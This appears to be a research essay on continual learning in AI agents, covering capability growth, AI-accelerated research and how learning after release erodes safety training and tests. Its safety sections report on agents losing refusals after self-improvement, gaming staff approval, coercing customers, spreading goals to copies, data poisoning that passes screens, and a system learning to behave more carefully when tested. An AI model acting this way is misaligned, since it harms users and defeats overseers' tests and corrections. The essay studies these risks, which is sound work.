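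## How quickly could capability grow this way?

How fast the freight company's agent improves depends on how much each round of learning adds and how long a round takes. If the company lets the agent test the wording of invoices, each test will take about a month, because the agent has to wait for customers to pay.

### A simple model of growth

Suppose that the first round of learning adds one unit of ability, and every later round adds $r$ times as much as the round before. After $n$ rounds, for any $r$ other than 1, the total is

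$$S_n = 1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1} = \frac{1-r^n}{1-r}.$$

If $r$ is below 1, the total approaches a ceiling of $1/(1-r)$. If $r$ is 1 or more, it has no ceiling.

| $r$ | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | None |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 1,164 | None |

After three rounds, a learner that will soon run out of improvements ($r = 0.9$) looks much like one that never will ($r = 1.1$), so short experiments reveal little about where learning ends up. Small changes in $r$ also have large effects when it is close to 1, since going from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the ceiling from 10 to 100. In practice, $r$ would change over time, rising when the learner finds a better way to learn and falling when it has used up the easy lessons.

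The other part of the model is time. If a learner spends a share $w$ of each round waiting on the world, and does everything else $s$ times as fast as before, its rounds speed up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}.$$

If a fifth of each round is spent waiting, thinking ten times as fast makes the round 3.6 times as fast, and thinking 100 times as fast makes it 4.8 times as fast. The speedup can't exceed five times, however fast the model thinks. The invoice test is almost all waiting, so a faster model would barely help, whereas fixing a bug involves waiting only for the test suite. If this kind of growth becomes fast, it should appear in programming and mathematics well before it appears in jobs that depend on how people react.

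The company could speed up the agent's learning by running several invoice tests at once, except when the agent needs the result of one test to design the next.

### What earlier experiments suggest about r

Nobody seems to have measured $r$ for an agent doing open-ended work, but several of the experiments on practice and tools give hints. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its own scaffold in Xu's experiment, each round added on average about half as many lines of code as the previous one. Lines of code are a poor measure of ability, but the pattern resembles $r = 0.5$. In Earthborne Rangers, going from 10 playthroughs to 18 made little difference. When GPT-5.4 kept revising its notes on visual puzzles, the later rounds made it worse at solving them, which no positive $r$ can represent.

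The Darwin Gödel Machine did better and was still improving late in its 80 rounds. In a version where the original agent made every change, gains tapered off quickly. This suggests that $r$ is higher when a learner also gets better at learning.

These tests are biased towards a low $r$, though. Gains on a board game with 21 objectives, or on a benchmark with a maximum score of 100%, have to shrink as the learner gets close to the top, so even a learner with unlimited potential would seem to level off.

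One hint that $r$ may be rising from one model to the next is that earlier models gained roughly nothing from extra practice at Earthborne Rangers, while Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives. In the table, a learner with an $r$ of 1.1 is only about a fifth ahead of one with an $r$ of 0.9 after three rounds, but more than a hundred times ahead after 50. So if better models push $r$ from 0.9 to 1.1, that small increase could have huge consequences and still go unnoticed for a long time, especially if each round takes a month.

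### Many copies pooling what they learn

One agent can do a limited number of jobs a day, but a company can run thousands of copies and combine what they learn. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, both discussed this possibility in 2025. A Google DeepMind paper from June 2026, *From AGI to ASI*, develops it further. According to sensemaker in *After AGI*, the paper examines what happens when people can copy human-level digital minds, speed them up and have them share experience. It defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in almost every field.

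According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese article about a DeepMind paper, the researchers imagine 1,000 copies of an AI increasing tenfold each year, to 100 million after five years. They argue that this could amount to superintelligence even if no copy ever exceeded human level, though they also list six obstacles. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, similarly expect that general intelligence may come from societies of agents that can do more together than any one model.

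A small calculation shows what pooling can and can't do. Suppose that a job has 500 equally common lessons to learn, and that each agent comes across one of them at random each day. If 1,000 agents pool their lessons overnight, they will have about

$$500\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{1000}\right) \approx 432$$

different lessons after one day. A single agent would need nearly three years to have as many experiences. But on the second day the 1,000 agents find fewer than 60 new lessons, because most of what they come across is already in the pool.

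Pooling also doesn't let copies skip steps. If there are ten further lessons, and an agent can understand each one only after learning the one before, then learning them all takes at least ten days with overnight pooling, whether there are a thousand copies or a million. In the simple model, more copies make each round bigger and may make it shorter, but they don't by themselves raise $r$. They would raise it if the copies were good at building on each other's ideas, as a community of scientists is.

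Cursor already does something like this when it trains one model on the interactions of all its users, although the company runs the process. Sharing notes can also work. In the simulated bank experiment, Mistral Large did better with Claude Sonnet 5's notes than with its own, but lessons about some tasks hardly helped with others. Customers such as the freight company may refuse to let their agents share what they learn. A mistaken lesson would also reach every copy at once. Pooling therefore seems most promising for general skills, such as finding the cause of an intermittent fault, but the evidence of transfer is weakest for those skills.

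### How fast developers build the next model

Learning after release also has to compete with new models, and AI may be helping developers build those faster, though companies' reports differ. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of it. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions.

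In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This may not contradict the report. The News International uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, and such systems can help a lot without changing the overall pace very much. If writing code took up a fifth of the lab's time and AI made it ten times as fast, research overall would go only about 22% faster. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after the lab had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, so the pace may have changed since the report. The report deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it is a formal finding and his remark is vague.

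Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing staff and reviewing internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration.

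Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

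The sum from the simple model shows why compounding matters so much, if $r$ applies to time instead of ability. Suppose the next generation of models takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The generations would take 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, so any number of them would fit into a year. No real process could continue like this for long, because building chips and running experiments take time. Even a well-measured doubling of speed doesn't show that the next doubling will come sooner.

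All this concerns developers' research, which may involve no learning after release. But it raises the standard that a learning agent has to meet. If developers now make as much progress in one year as they used to make in two, an agent that has spent a year learning on the job has to compete with much better new models. The new models could use its notes, but most of the growth in what the freight company's system can do would then come from replacing the model.

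### Could the change be sudden?

Several AI safety researchers tried to make Soares's prediction more concrete by asking what could cause a sudden jump. They mainly suggested that one missing skill might hold back many others. Suppose an agent can complete a three-month project only if it both programs well and keeps track of what it has done. New models raise its chance of programming well enough from 50% to 95%, but its chance of keeping track stays at 2%. Its success rate then rises from 1% to 1.9%, which hardly anyone would notice. If a better memory then raises its chance of keeping track to 90%, its success rate jumps to about 86%, even though most of the work behind that jump happened earlier.

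The missing piece could be something other than memory. A system might work out how it is trained and deployed, and use this knowledge to plan better. It might find a better way to learn from low-quality data. Or it might come across an explanation of how to reason in some field, and then do a week's worth of thinking with the computation it used to need for a day's worth. The right prompt might also draw out abilities the model already had. That would be elicitation in Li and Liu's sense, so it could surprise people without taking the system beyond its training.

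Results can jump without a jump in any one skill. If a project has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of projects. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37%, and at 99.9% in 90%. Steady progress on single steps would therefore look like a sudden change to someone who measured only finished projects.

Byrnes expects a profound change when AI systems become capable of open-ended learning, but he doesn't think it has to happen overnight. He guesses it will be more gradual than a single training run with a better setup, perhaps taking a couple of years, and he expects people to squander that time. When a commenter argued that capabilities should grow gradually because they depend on computing power, Byrnes replied that open-ended learning is a separate route to improvement.

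Pope makes the most detailed case for gradual change. He notes that OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, so large models don't seem to produce many relevant surprises. He also looked at experiments in which one learning process trains another. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner process as in the outer one, but later researchers removed almost all of the inner computation and got about the same performance. Pope takes this as a sign that developers don't have an untapped, much faster learning process that could suddenly overtake training, as human culture overtook evolution.

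If AI systems do AI research, he still expects progress to speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. But he doubts that such research, or a search for new training data, would produce as large a relative jump as culture did.

Pope wrote in 2023, and his evidence is mostly about training. A smooth relationship between computation and performance at release doesn't show how much a model will gain from six months of notes, tools and experiments. But the kink he describes fits METR's estimate for Anthropic quite well. Doubling the rate of progress is a big change, but far smaller than the factor of 100,000 in his comparison between culture and evolution.

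### Is there a continual learning overhang?

An overhang is unused potential that becomes available as soon as someone removes an obstacle. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, argues that today's models may have one. They contain far more knowledge than any person and can hold hundreds of pages in their context windows, but they have no way to move what they learn from the window into the weights. If someone found a good way to do this, a model that already had the knowledge of many experts might suddenly be able to build on it.

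The essay points to two designs from Google researchers. In one, called Titans, part of the network is a memory with its own weights, which change while the model reads. Surprising text causes larger updates, and the network learns during training what to store and what to forget. The other, Hope, has several blocks of weights that change at different rates. The fast blocks pick up new material, and the slow ones retain lasting knowledge.

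In one test, models had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very little written material, from text in their context windows. An ordinary model lost much of its Manchu after starting on Kalamang. A model with three levels of memory that change at different speeds did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language. This is evidence that such a design can reduce forgetting.

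But the experiments were tiny by current standards, so they don't show what would happen in a leading model. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters, and the largest Hope model had 1.3 billion. The researchers also added the memory blocks to a Llama model with about eight billion parameters and trained it on a further 15 billion tokens.

Even if the methods worked at full scale, there are reasons to doubt that much ability is waiting behind this one obstacle:

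- Scaffolds may already be good enough. Airplanes don't flap their wings, and an agent with a long context window, good notes and good search may not need to change its weights. Some of the overhang would then have been used up already, a little at a time, as memory features improved.
- Models may lack the right practice. One reader of the essay argued that the main bottleneck is data, because books and web pages seldom show someone failing, getting feedback and learning from it. A network with an excellent memory might still not know how to learn from experience.
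- The first version may be shallow. A model could absorb a company's habits and vocabulary without being able to train itself in a difficult new skill, as developers now do with reinforcement learning on tasks they choose. It would be worth a lot to employers, but wouldn't open up new fields.

Mirtaheri and colleagues' comparison gives some support to the first point. Weight updates added little once their small model could reread its own records, and they should have added more if the overhang were large. But this is only one short experiment, so the evidence is far from decisive.

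The essay's precedent also suggests a less abrupt change than the word "overhang" implies. METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, where length is how long the tasks take people. This length doubled about every seven months over six years, but from 2024 it seems to have doubled every four to five months, a speedup many people credit to reinforcement learning. Yearly growth went from a factor of about 3.3 to about six. The essay suggests that continual learning could bring a similar acceleration, which developers would have months or years to notice.

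### What forecasters expected

A small 2026 survey asked AI safety researchers when agents capable of effective continual learning would be widespread. Of the seven who answered, five gave less than a 50% chance that this would happen within three years, and three of those gave less than 30%. But four out of six thought the first transformative AI systems, which the survey defined as able to do the work behind most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages, were more likely than not to be continual learners. The two results are compatible, since continual learning could take more than three years to become widespread and still arrive before transformative AI.

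The survey had too few respondents to support strong conclusions. One person changing their mind would move the first result by 14 percentage points, and the organisers, who were writing about the risks of continual learning at the time, called the survey low-effort. Answers to each forecasting question spanned 70 percentage points. They also depended on the definition used. One researcher who gave 40% would have said 65% if the question had counted working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. Another expected to wait 10 to 15 years, while a third suspected that AI companies might already be close, because their internal agents share so much through code and skill files.

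Public forecasts from 2025 differed just as widely. In October, Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, listed continual learning among several problems with AI agents that would take about a decade to solve. In December, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic thought it would probably be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Mowshowitz predicted in February 2026 that skills and context would achieve most of what continual learning is meant to, and that this would be clear within the year.

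So far, Mowshowitz looks right about the method. Agents now learn mostly through notes, saved skills and better scaffolds, and the newest models get more out of them. It is more doubtful that this is good enough, because notes can quickly degrade and gains can quickly level off. The verdict on Douglas's forecast depends on what counts as "satisfying", but no published test shows an agent that keeps improving at a job for months, as a good new employee would.

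*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI, describes a leading model that updates its weights every day by early 2027. Cursor's five-hour cycle is already faster. But Cursor's model is specialised for programming, and in the scenario, frequent updates are followed by a much more efficient way of learning from each task, which hasn't visibly happened.

Patel's forecast is easier to test. In June 2025, he gave 2032 as his median date for an AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. After six months as his video editor, for example, it would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. He expected early versions to be much weaker than people. He compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers are still improving. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI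 2027*, gave a 50% chance that Patel's milestone would arrive by the end of 2028, because AI systems would by then be speeding up AI research and an advance expected in 2032 might come years earlier. METR's findings at Anthropic make that argument more plausible than it was in 2025, although faster research on well-specified tasks may not bring the same improvement in learning from the vague feedback a video editor gets.

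## What happens to safety training and safety tests when a system keeps learning?

Before release, developers train a model to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, then test whether it does. Suppose the freight agent passes these tests and spends the next two years getting much better at its job. Soares predicts that, in the extreme case, a system's abilities would carry over to new fields but its alignment (its tendency to want what its developers intended) would not. Other researchers expect alignment to carry over more easily than ability.

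### Ev and her humans

Byrnes's designer, who built humans 100,000 years ago and came back today, is called Ev in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. She wanted each human to pass on as many genes as possible. She gave humans drives that led to this, such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sweet food, rather than making them want it directly. The drives worked well when she tested them in Africa.

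When Ev returns, she finds ice cream, video games and contraceptive pills. People have the same drives but have invented new ways to satisfy them, many of which do nothing for their genes. Some people take drugs to change the drives themselves, such as Ozempic for hunger. Hardly anyone wants what Ev wanted. If they did, men would pay large sums to donate sperm. The difference between people's drives and Ev's aim mattered little in Africa, where satisfying the drives usually served her aim anyway, but it mattered more as people's knowledge gave them more options.

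Something similar could happen to the freight agent. Suppose training taught it to value the staff's approval when its developers meant it to value working software. In its first month, the only way it knows to win approval is to fix the bug. By its second year, it has learned that one manager approves anything submitted late on a Friday, so it can win approval without fixing the bug.

Some writers think Ev should be fairly pleased, since humans are numerous and still have children. Byrnes replies that Ev is fictional, so readers can give her any final aim they like, but she would be surprised whichever they chose. He accepts that AI developers, unlike Ev, can test a system in a sandbox, examine its internal workings and, most importantly, supervise it while it runs. Ev was away for 100,000 years, so the story is mainly a warning about systems that learn for a long time with little supervision.

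### Is it easier to know what people want than to achieve it?

Those who disagree point out that people can judge an outcome without knowing how to bring it about. Byrnes, summarising this view, says he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against one. An AI system could likewise learn what people want long before it can achieve it, and these preferences could then guide whatever abilities it gained later.

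Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) gives several reasons for the claim in its title. When developers train a model on human feedback, the part that learns to score its outputs is often a small addition to a much larger model, and it works well. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Young children know what they want well before they can get it. A system unsure whether an outcome is good can also assume it is bad and avoid it, but such caution won't help it carry out a difficult plan. Pope takes a similar view.

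These are good reasons to think that a capable system will understand what people want, but it could still act against their interests, as a con artist does. Millidge acknowledges that he doesn't fully understand how to make values guide a system's behaviour. He also warns that a system trained hard against a learned judge may find the judge's weaknesses, as in the earlier example of a judge that always missed certain mistakes.

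*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, argues that a learner tends to correct flaws in its abilities but not flaws in its values. Suppose a quirk in the training data taught a model that answers to logarithm problems start with a 2. When it uses a wrong answer in calculations for a bridge, the result makes no sense, so it looks for the error and fixes it. Suppose instead that training meant to make the model kind also taught it to want people to depend on it. The model might notice this desire, but it won't discover that the desire is a mistake through a failed calculation, and if it decides to change, its current values will determine how.

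The argument is strong for an unsupervised system. A supervised system gets outside feedback on its behaviour, because customers complain and managers check its work, though they can object only to what they notice. Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because the optimists imagine people taking part at nearly every step. He doesn't expect that involvement to last, and leans towards pessimism.

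Experiments on training before release give some support to the pessimists. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training models on documents about either aligned or misaligned AI, between pre-training and post-training. The documents affected the models' behaviour in situations similar to the training material, but had less effect in situations that were less similar. On realistic chat and agent tests, the model trained on aligned documents did about as well as the one trained on misaligned documents. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in a safety test. Its score on that test improved, but it did no better on separate automated audits. These results show that some kinds of safety training can fail to carry over to different situations, although other kinds may do better.

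### How goals could change after release

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay from a series on agents that keep learning, describes three ways a system's goals could change during use: through what its work rewards, reflection, and contact with other copies of itself.

Developers can choose their training tasks carefully and remove ones that reward bad behaviour. After release, a system that keeps learning is trained by its job, which nobody designed with alignment in mind. Just as people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, the freight agent might learn that vague legal threats get invoices paid sooner. A bad habit may also spread beyond the task that taught it. Researchers have found that training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which they call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment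 Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that general bad behaviour fitted the training data better than the narrow habit alone. A model could learn only the narrow habit if the researchers added a penalty for changing its other behaviour, but not otherwise.

An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. Suppose the freight company tells its agent to keep customers happy and to collect every debt. When these instructions conflict, the agent might decide that debts come first and record this as a principle. It might then demand payment from a customer whose warehouse has just burned down. The essay's broader example is utilitarianism, which replaces many ordinary moral intuitions with the single aim of maximising welfare. Such a change can improve people's values, as when they come to care about animals, or lead them to justify atrocities. If the agent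 keeps notes, the change could last. Researchers disagree about how likely agents are to question their basic goals, though some developers encourage them to. Anthropic, for example, writes in its constitution for its Claude models that it hopes Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them.

Copies that share a memory could pass goals to one another. Something similar has already happened when chatbots with a "spiral" persona persuaded users to post prompts that would recreate the persona elsewhere. Alex Mallen argues that the goals most likely to spread are those that favour gaining long-term influence, because only a system with such goals has a reason to spread them. Notes are normally safer than changes to the weights because people can read them, but a system whose whole character is in a few text files can copy itself without having to steal a large file of weights.

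### What happened to refusals

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether ordinary self-improvement makes agents less safe. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing bugs from SWE-bench Verified and writing down strategies that worked. The researchers then asked it to write harmful software, with and without these notes. In another experiment, a search procedure spent 20 rounds improving the workflow of an agent that wrote short programs. The researchers also tried reminding the first agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, and the second to consider safety when combining answers.

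| What the agent improved | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its notes | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Its notes | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Its workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Its workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The notes reduced refusals by 45 percentage points even though the weights hadn't changed. In the remaining 25% of cases, the agent neither refused nor succeeded, so the rise in successful attacks understates how much caution it had lost. The reminder restored only about 28% of the lost refusals.

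The new workflow looked harmless. It wrote three answers and combined them, and the step that combined them tended to prefer the most detailed answer, which a refusal seldom is. If each answer is a refusal 36.3% of the time, and the workflow refuses only when all three are refusals, it will refuse

$$0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$$

of requests. This is close to the measured 5.6%, although three answers from one model are unlikely to be fully independent. A system can evidently become much less safe without any change in what its model would do on a single attempt.

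A single event can also change an agent's behaviour. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By contrast, models that trained on tasks they had set themselves became less safe gradually over 200 steps, even though the tasks contained nothing harmful. Further safety training raised one such model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before it trained on its own tasks.

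These models are old, and newer ones may retain their training better. To test the effect of notes, the study mainly compared an agent that had them with one that didn't, so it is hard to tell whether the strategies in the notes weakened the agent's caution or whether any prompt full of coding advice would have done so. An agent that refuses fewer requests also hasn't necessarily acquired bad goals. But the study is good evidence that a system can lose some of its safety training while learning to do ordinary work, without anyone attacking it.

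Simple precautions sometimes helped a lot. When agents looked for tools online, the best model rejected only 7.3% of projects containing hidden malicious code. When told to check for safety first, it rejected 69%.

### Why screening the training data isn't enough

A company that updates its agent's weights can check the new training data for harmful material. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) reported that a Claude model, given enough attempts, wrote training data that passed a screen like those Anthropic uses but made a small research model misaligned. This was a deliberate stress test of one defence among several, and it doesn't show how often such data would arise by accident.

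Unwanted traits can also survive when a developer removes the harmful examples. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers instructed a model to behave badly and had it produce records of an agent at work. They then removed the harmful actions and trained other models on the rest, but those models still became misaligned. The wording or the order in which the agent used its tools may have carried the trait, but the experiment didn't determine which. A system that learns from its own records may therefore keep the tendency behind its worst actions even if a filter removes those actions.

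Tests of the model can miss hidden weaknesses too. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved that no test of a model's answers, however thorough, can guarantee that the model will still behave well after its next weight update. Two models can give identical answers to every question and still respond differently to training. Imagine a model that multiplies its input by two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. With weights of 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1, the product is 1, so no question can distinguish the two versions. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the other one. If the step subtracts a tenth of the other weight, the products become

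$$(1-0.1)(1-0.1)=0.81 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (10-0.01)(0.1-1)\approx -9.0.$$

The same update changes the first version slightly but reverses the second. Bakman and colleagues also built language models that passed standard safety tests and became badly misaligned after one harmless update. They made these models fragile on purpose, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does. Still, to learn how its system will respond to updates, a developer has to update it and test it again, or examine its weights.

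### From one test to a whole trajectory

A safety test at release measures the system as it is then. If the weights and memory stay fixed, people go on using that same system. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Fazl Barez imagines a system that keeps learning, a coding assistant called CodeBot that refuses to write malware. After release, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. Since CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it gradually refuses less. It also picks up hacking techniques from legitimate security researchers. Within six months, its safety report no longer describes it accurately. Continual testing may not solve the problem, because CodeBot could learn to recognise tests and be more careful during them.

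Barez is concerned with changes to the weights and excludes memory, but the coding agent with notes in Shao and colleagues' study shows that memory can make a test out of date as well. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, cover both. They write a system's response to an input $x$ as a draw from

$$p(\,\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x),$$

where $z_{s,t}$ is the system's state at turn $t$ of session $s$, including its memories and weights. In a frozen system, $z$ never changes, so one set of tests can describe it. In a learning system, $z$ depends on everything that has happened to that copy, and two customers' agents may become quite different.

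One proposal is to test how a system changes as it learns. Before release, testers would run many copies through long series of sessions with simulated users, some ordinary and some hostile. At regular intervals, they would pause each copy's learning and measure its abilities and behaviour. The results would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how often. Testers could also train a monitor to predict, from a system's current state and upcoming work, whether it is likely to become unsafe. After release, an operator could use the monitor's warnings to intervene early.

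Such forecasts might fail for two reasons. Tiny differences between copies could grow, as they do in weather. If a difference doubles every session, one of 0.001 passes 1 after ten sessions, and measuring it a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten more. The copies could also settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which the simulated runs never reach. If one agent in 1,000 starts behaving badly in ordinary use, a hundred simulated runs would have only about a 10% chance of including one, but 10,000 customers' agents would include about ten. The sudden change after a single refund suggests that these problems could arise in practice.

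Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing systems that are easier to predict. A developer could limit how much experience an agent accumulates between tests, or pause its learning and restore an earlier version when the monitor can no longer predict its behavior. The proposal is sensible but mostly untried. Realistically simulating months of connected events would also be hard, such as a dispute with a customer that starts in March and affects how the agent reads a complaint in July.

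### Could a system relearn what its developer withheld?

Developers sometimes leave dangerous material out of training so that a model never learns it. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that removing cyberattack material reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%.

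The removal therefore lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, but the model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor. Much of its hacking ability presumably came from getting better at programming in general, which Moonshot didn't want to remove. The score also describes the model at release, so it doesn't show how much the model could regain from notes, documents or further training.

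Kimi may be able to regain some hacking ability. Bakman and colleagues cite earlier research in which models recovered deliberately removed knowledge after training on related material. Kimi's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can train it further. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, its context window holds a million tokens, enough for several textbooks. To relearn hacking, a model that already programs well probably needs facts and procedures, which notes can convey well, rather than the kind of deep new concept that Byrnes thinks a model can't get from text.

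Withholding material can still make misuse slower and more expensive, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites research that found it to be the strongest current defence against people who retrain a model for harmful purposes. But that defence may not work for a system that keeps learning. A company could filter what its agent learns after release, but a patient attacker might supply the material in small pieces that each look innocent. If the agent keeps its knowledge as text, the filter can check everything the agent has stored and may detect what the pieces add up to, but knowledge stored in the weights is much harder to find.

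### Readable memories and repeated tests

Learning after release could also make systems safer. A manager at the freight company could open the agent's notes, find the line recommending legal threats, and delete it. With a fixed model, she might see the threatening letters but not the reason for them. A monitor could read the notes of thousands of agents. However, an agent's notes might leave out something that influences its behaviour.

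Corrections could also last. If an agent handles a new situation badly, its developer could train it on that case within days instead of waiting for the next model. The developer might even add a little training in good character every day to offset whatever the agent learns on the job. An honest agent that remembers its past work could also explain its decisions better. But *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cautions that methods that work well for teaching skills may not work as well for teaching values. It also predicts that AI companies will be reluctant to offer the public systems whose weights can change without limit. Companies might instead use such systems internally and release tested snapshots, in which case the greatest risks would arise inside the companies.

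Rules could require new tests when a system changes enough. Barez argues that AI regulation in the EU, the UK and the US mostly assumes a clear line between developing a product and using it. He suggests limiting how far a system may drift from the version that passed its tests, retesting it automatically if it passes that limit, and keeping detailed logs of what it has learned. Medical regulators face a similar problem with devices that learn, and researchers in that field have proposed running standard tests while the devices keep learning.

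The EU's AI Act partly allows for learning after release. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as one, even if they come from learning. This works best when the provider can describe in advance how the system will change, which would be difficult for an agent that chooses its own lessons. An agent that handles freight invoices probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway, so the company would have to decide when to test it again. The company could keep a fixed set of requests that the agent should refuse, test a copy of the agent on them whenever its notes or scripts change, and then delete the copy so that the agent doesn't learn from the test.
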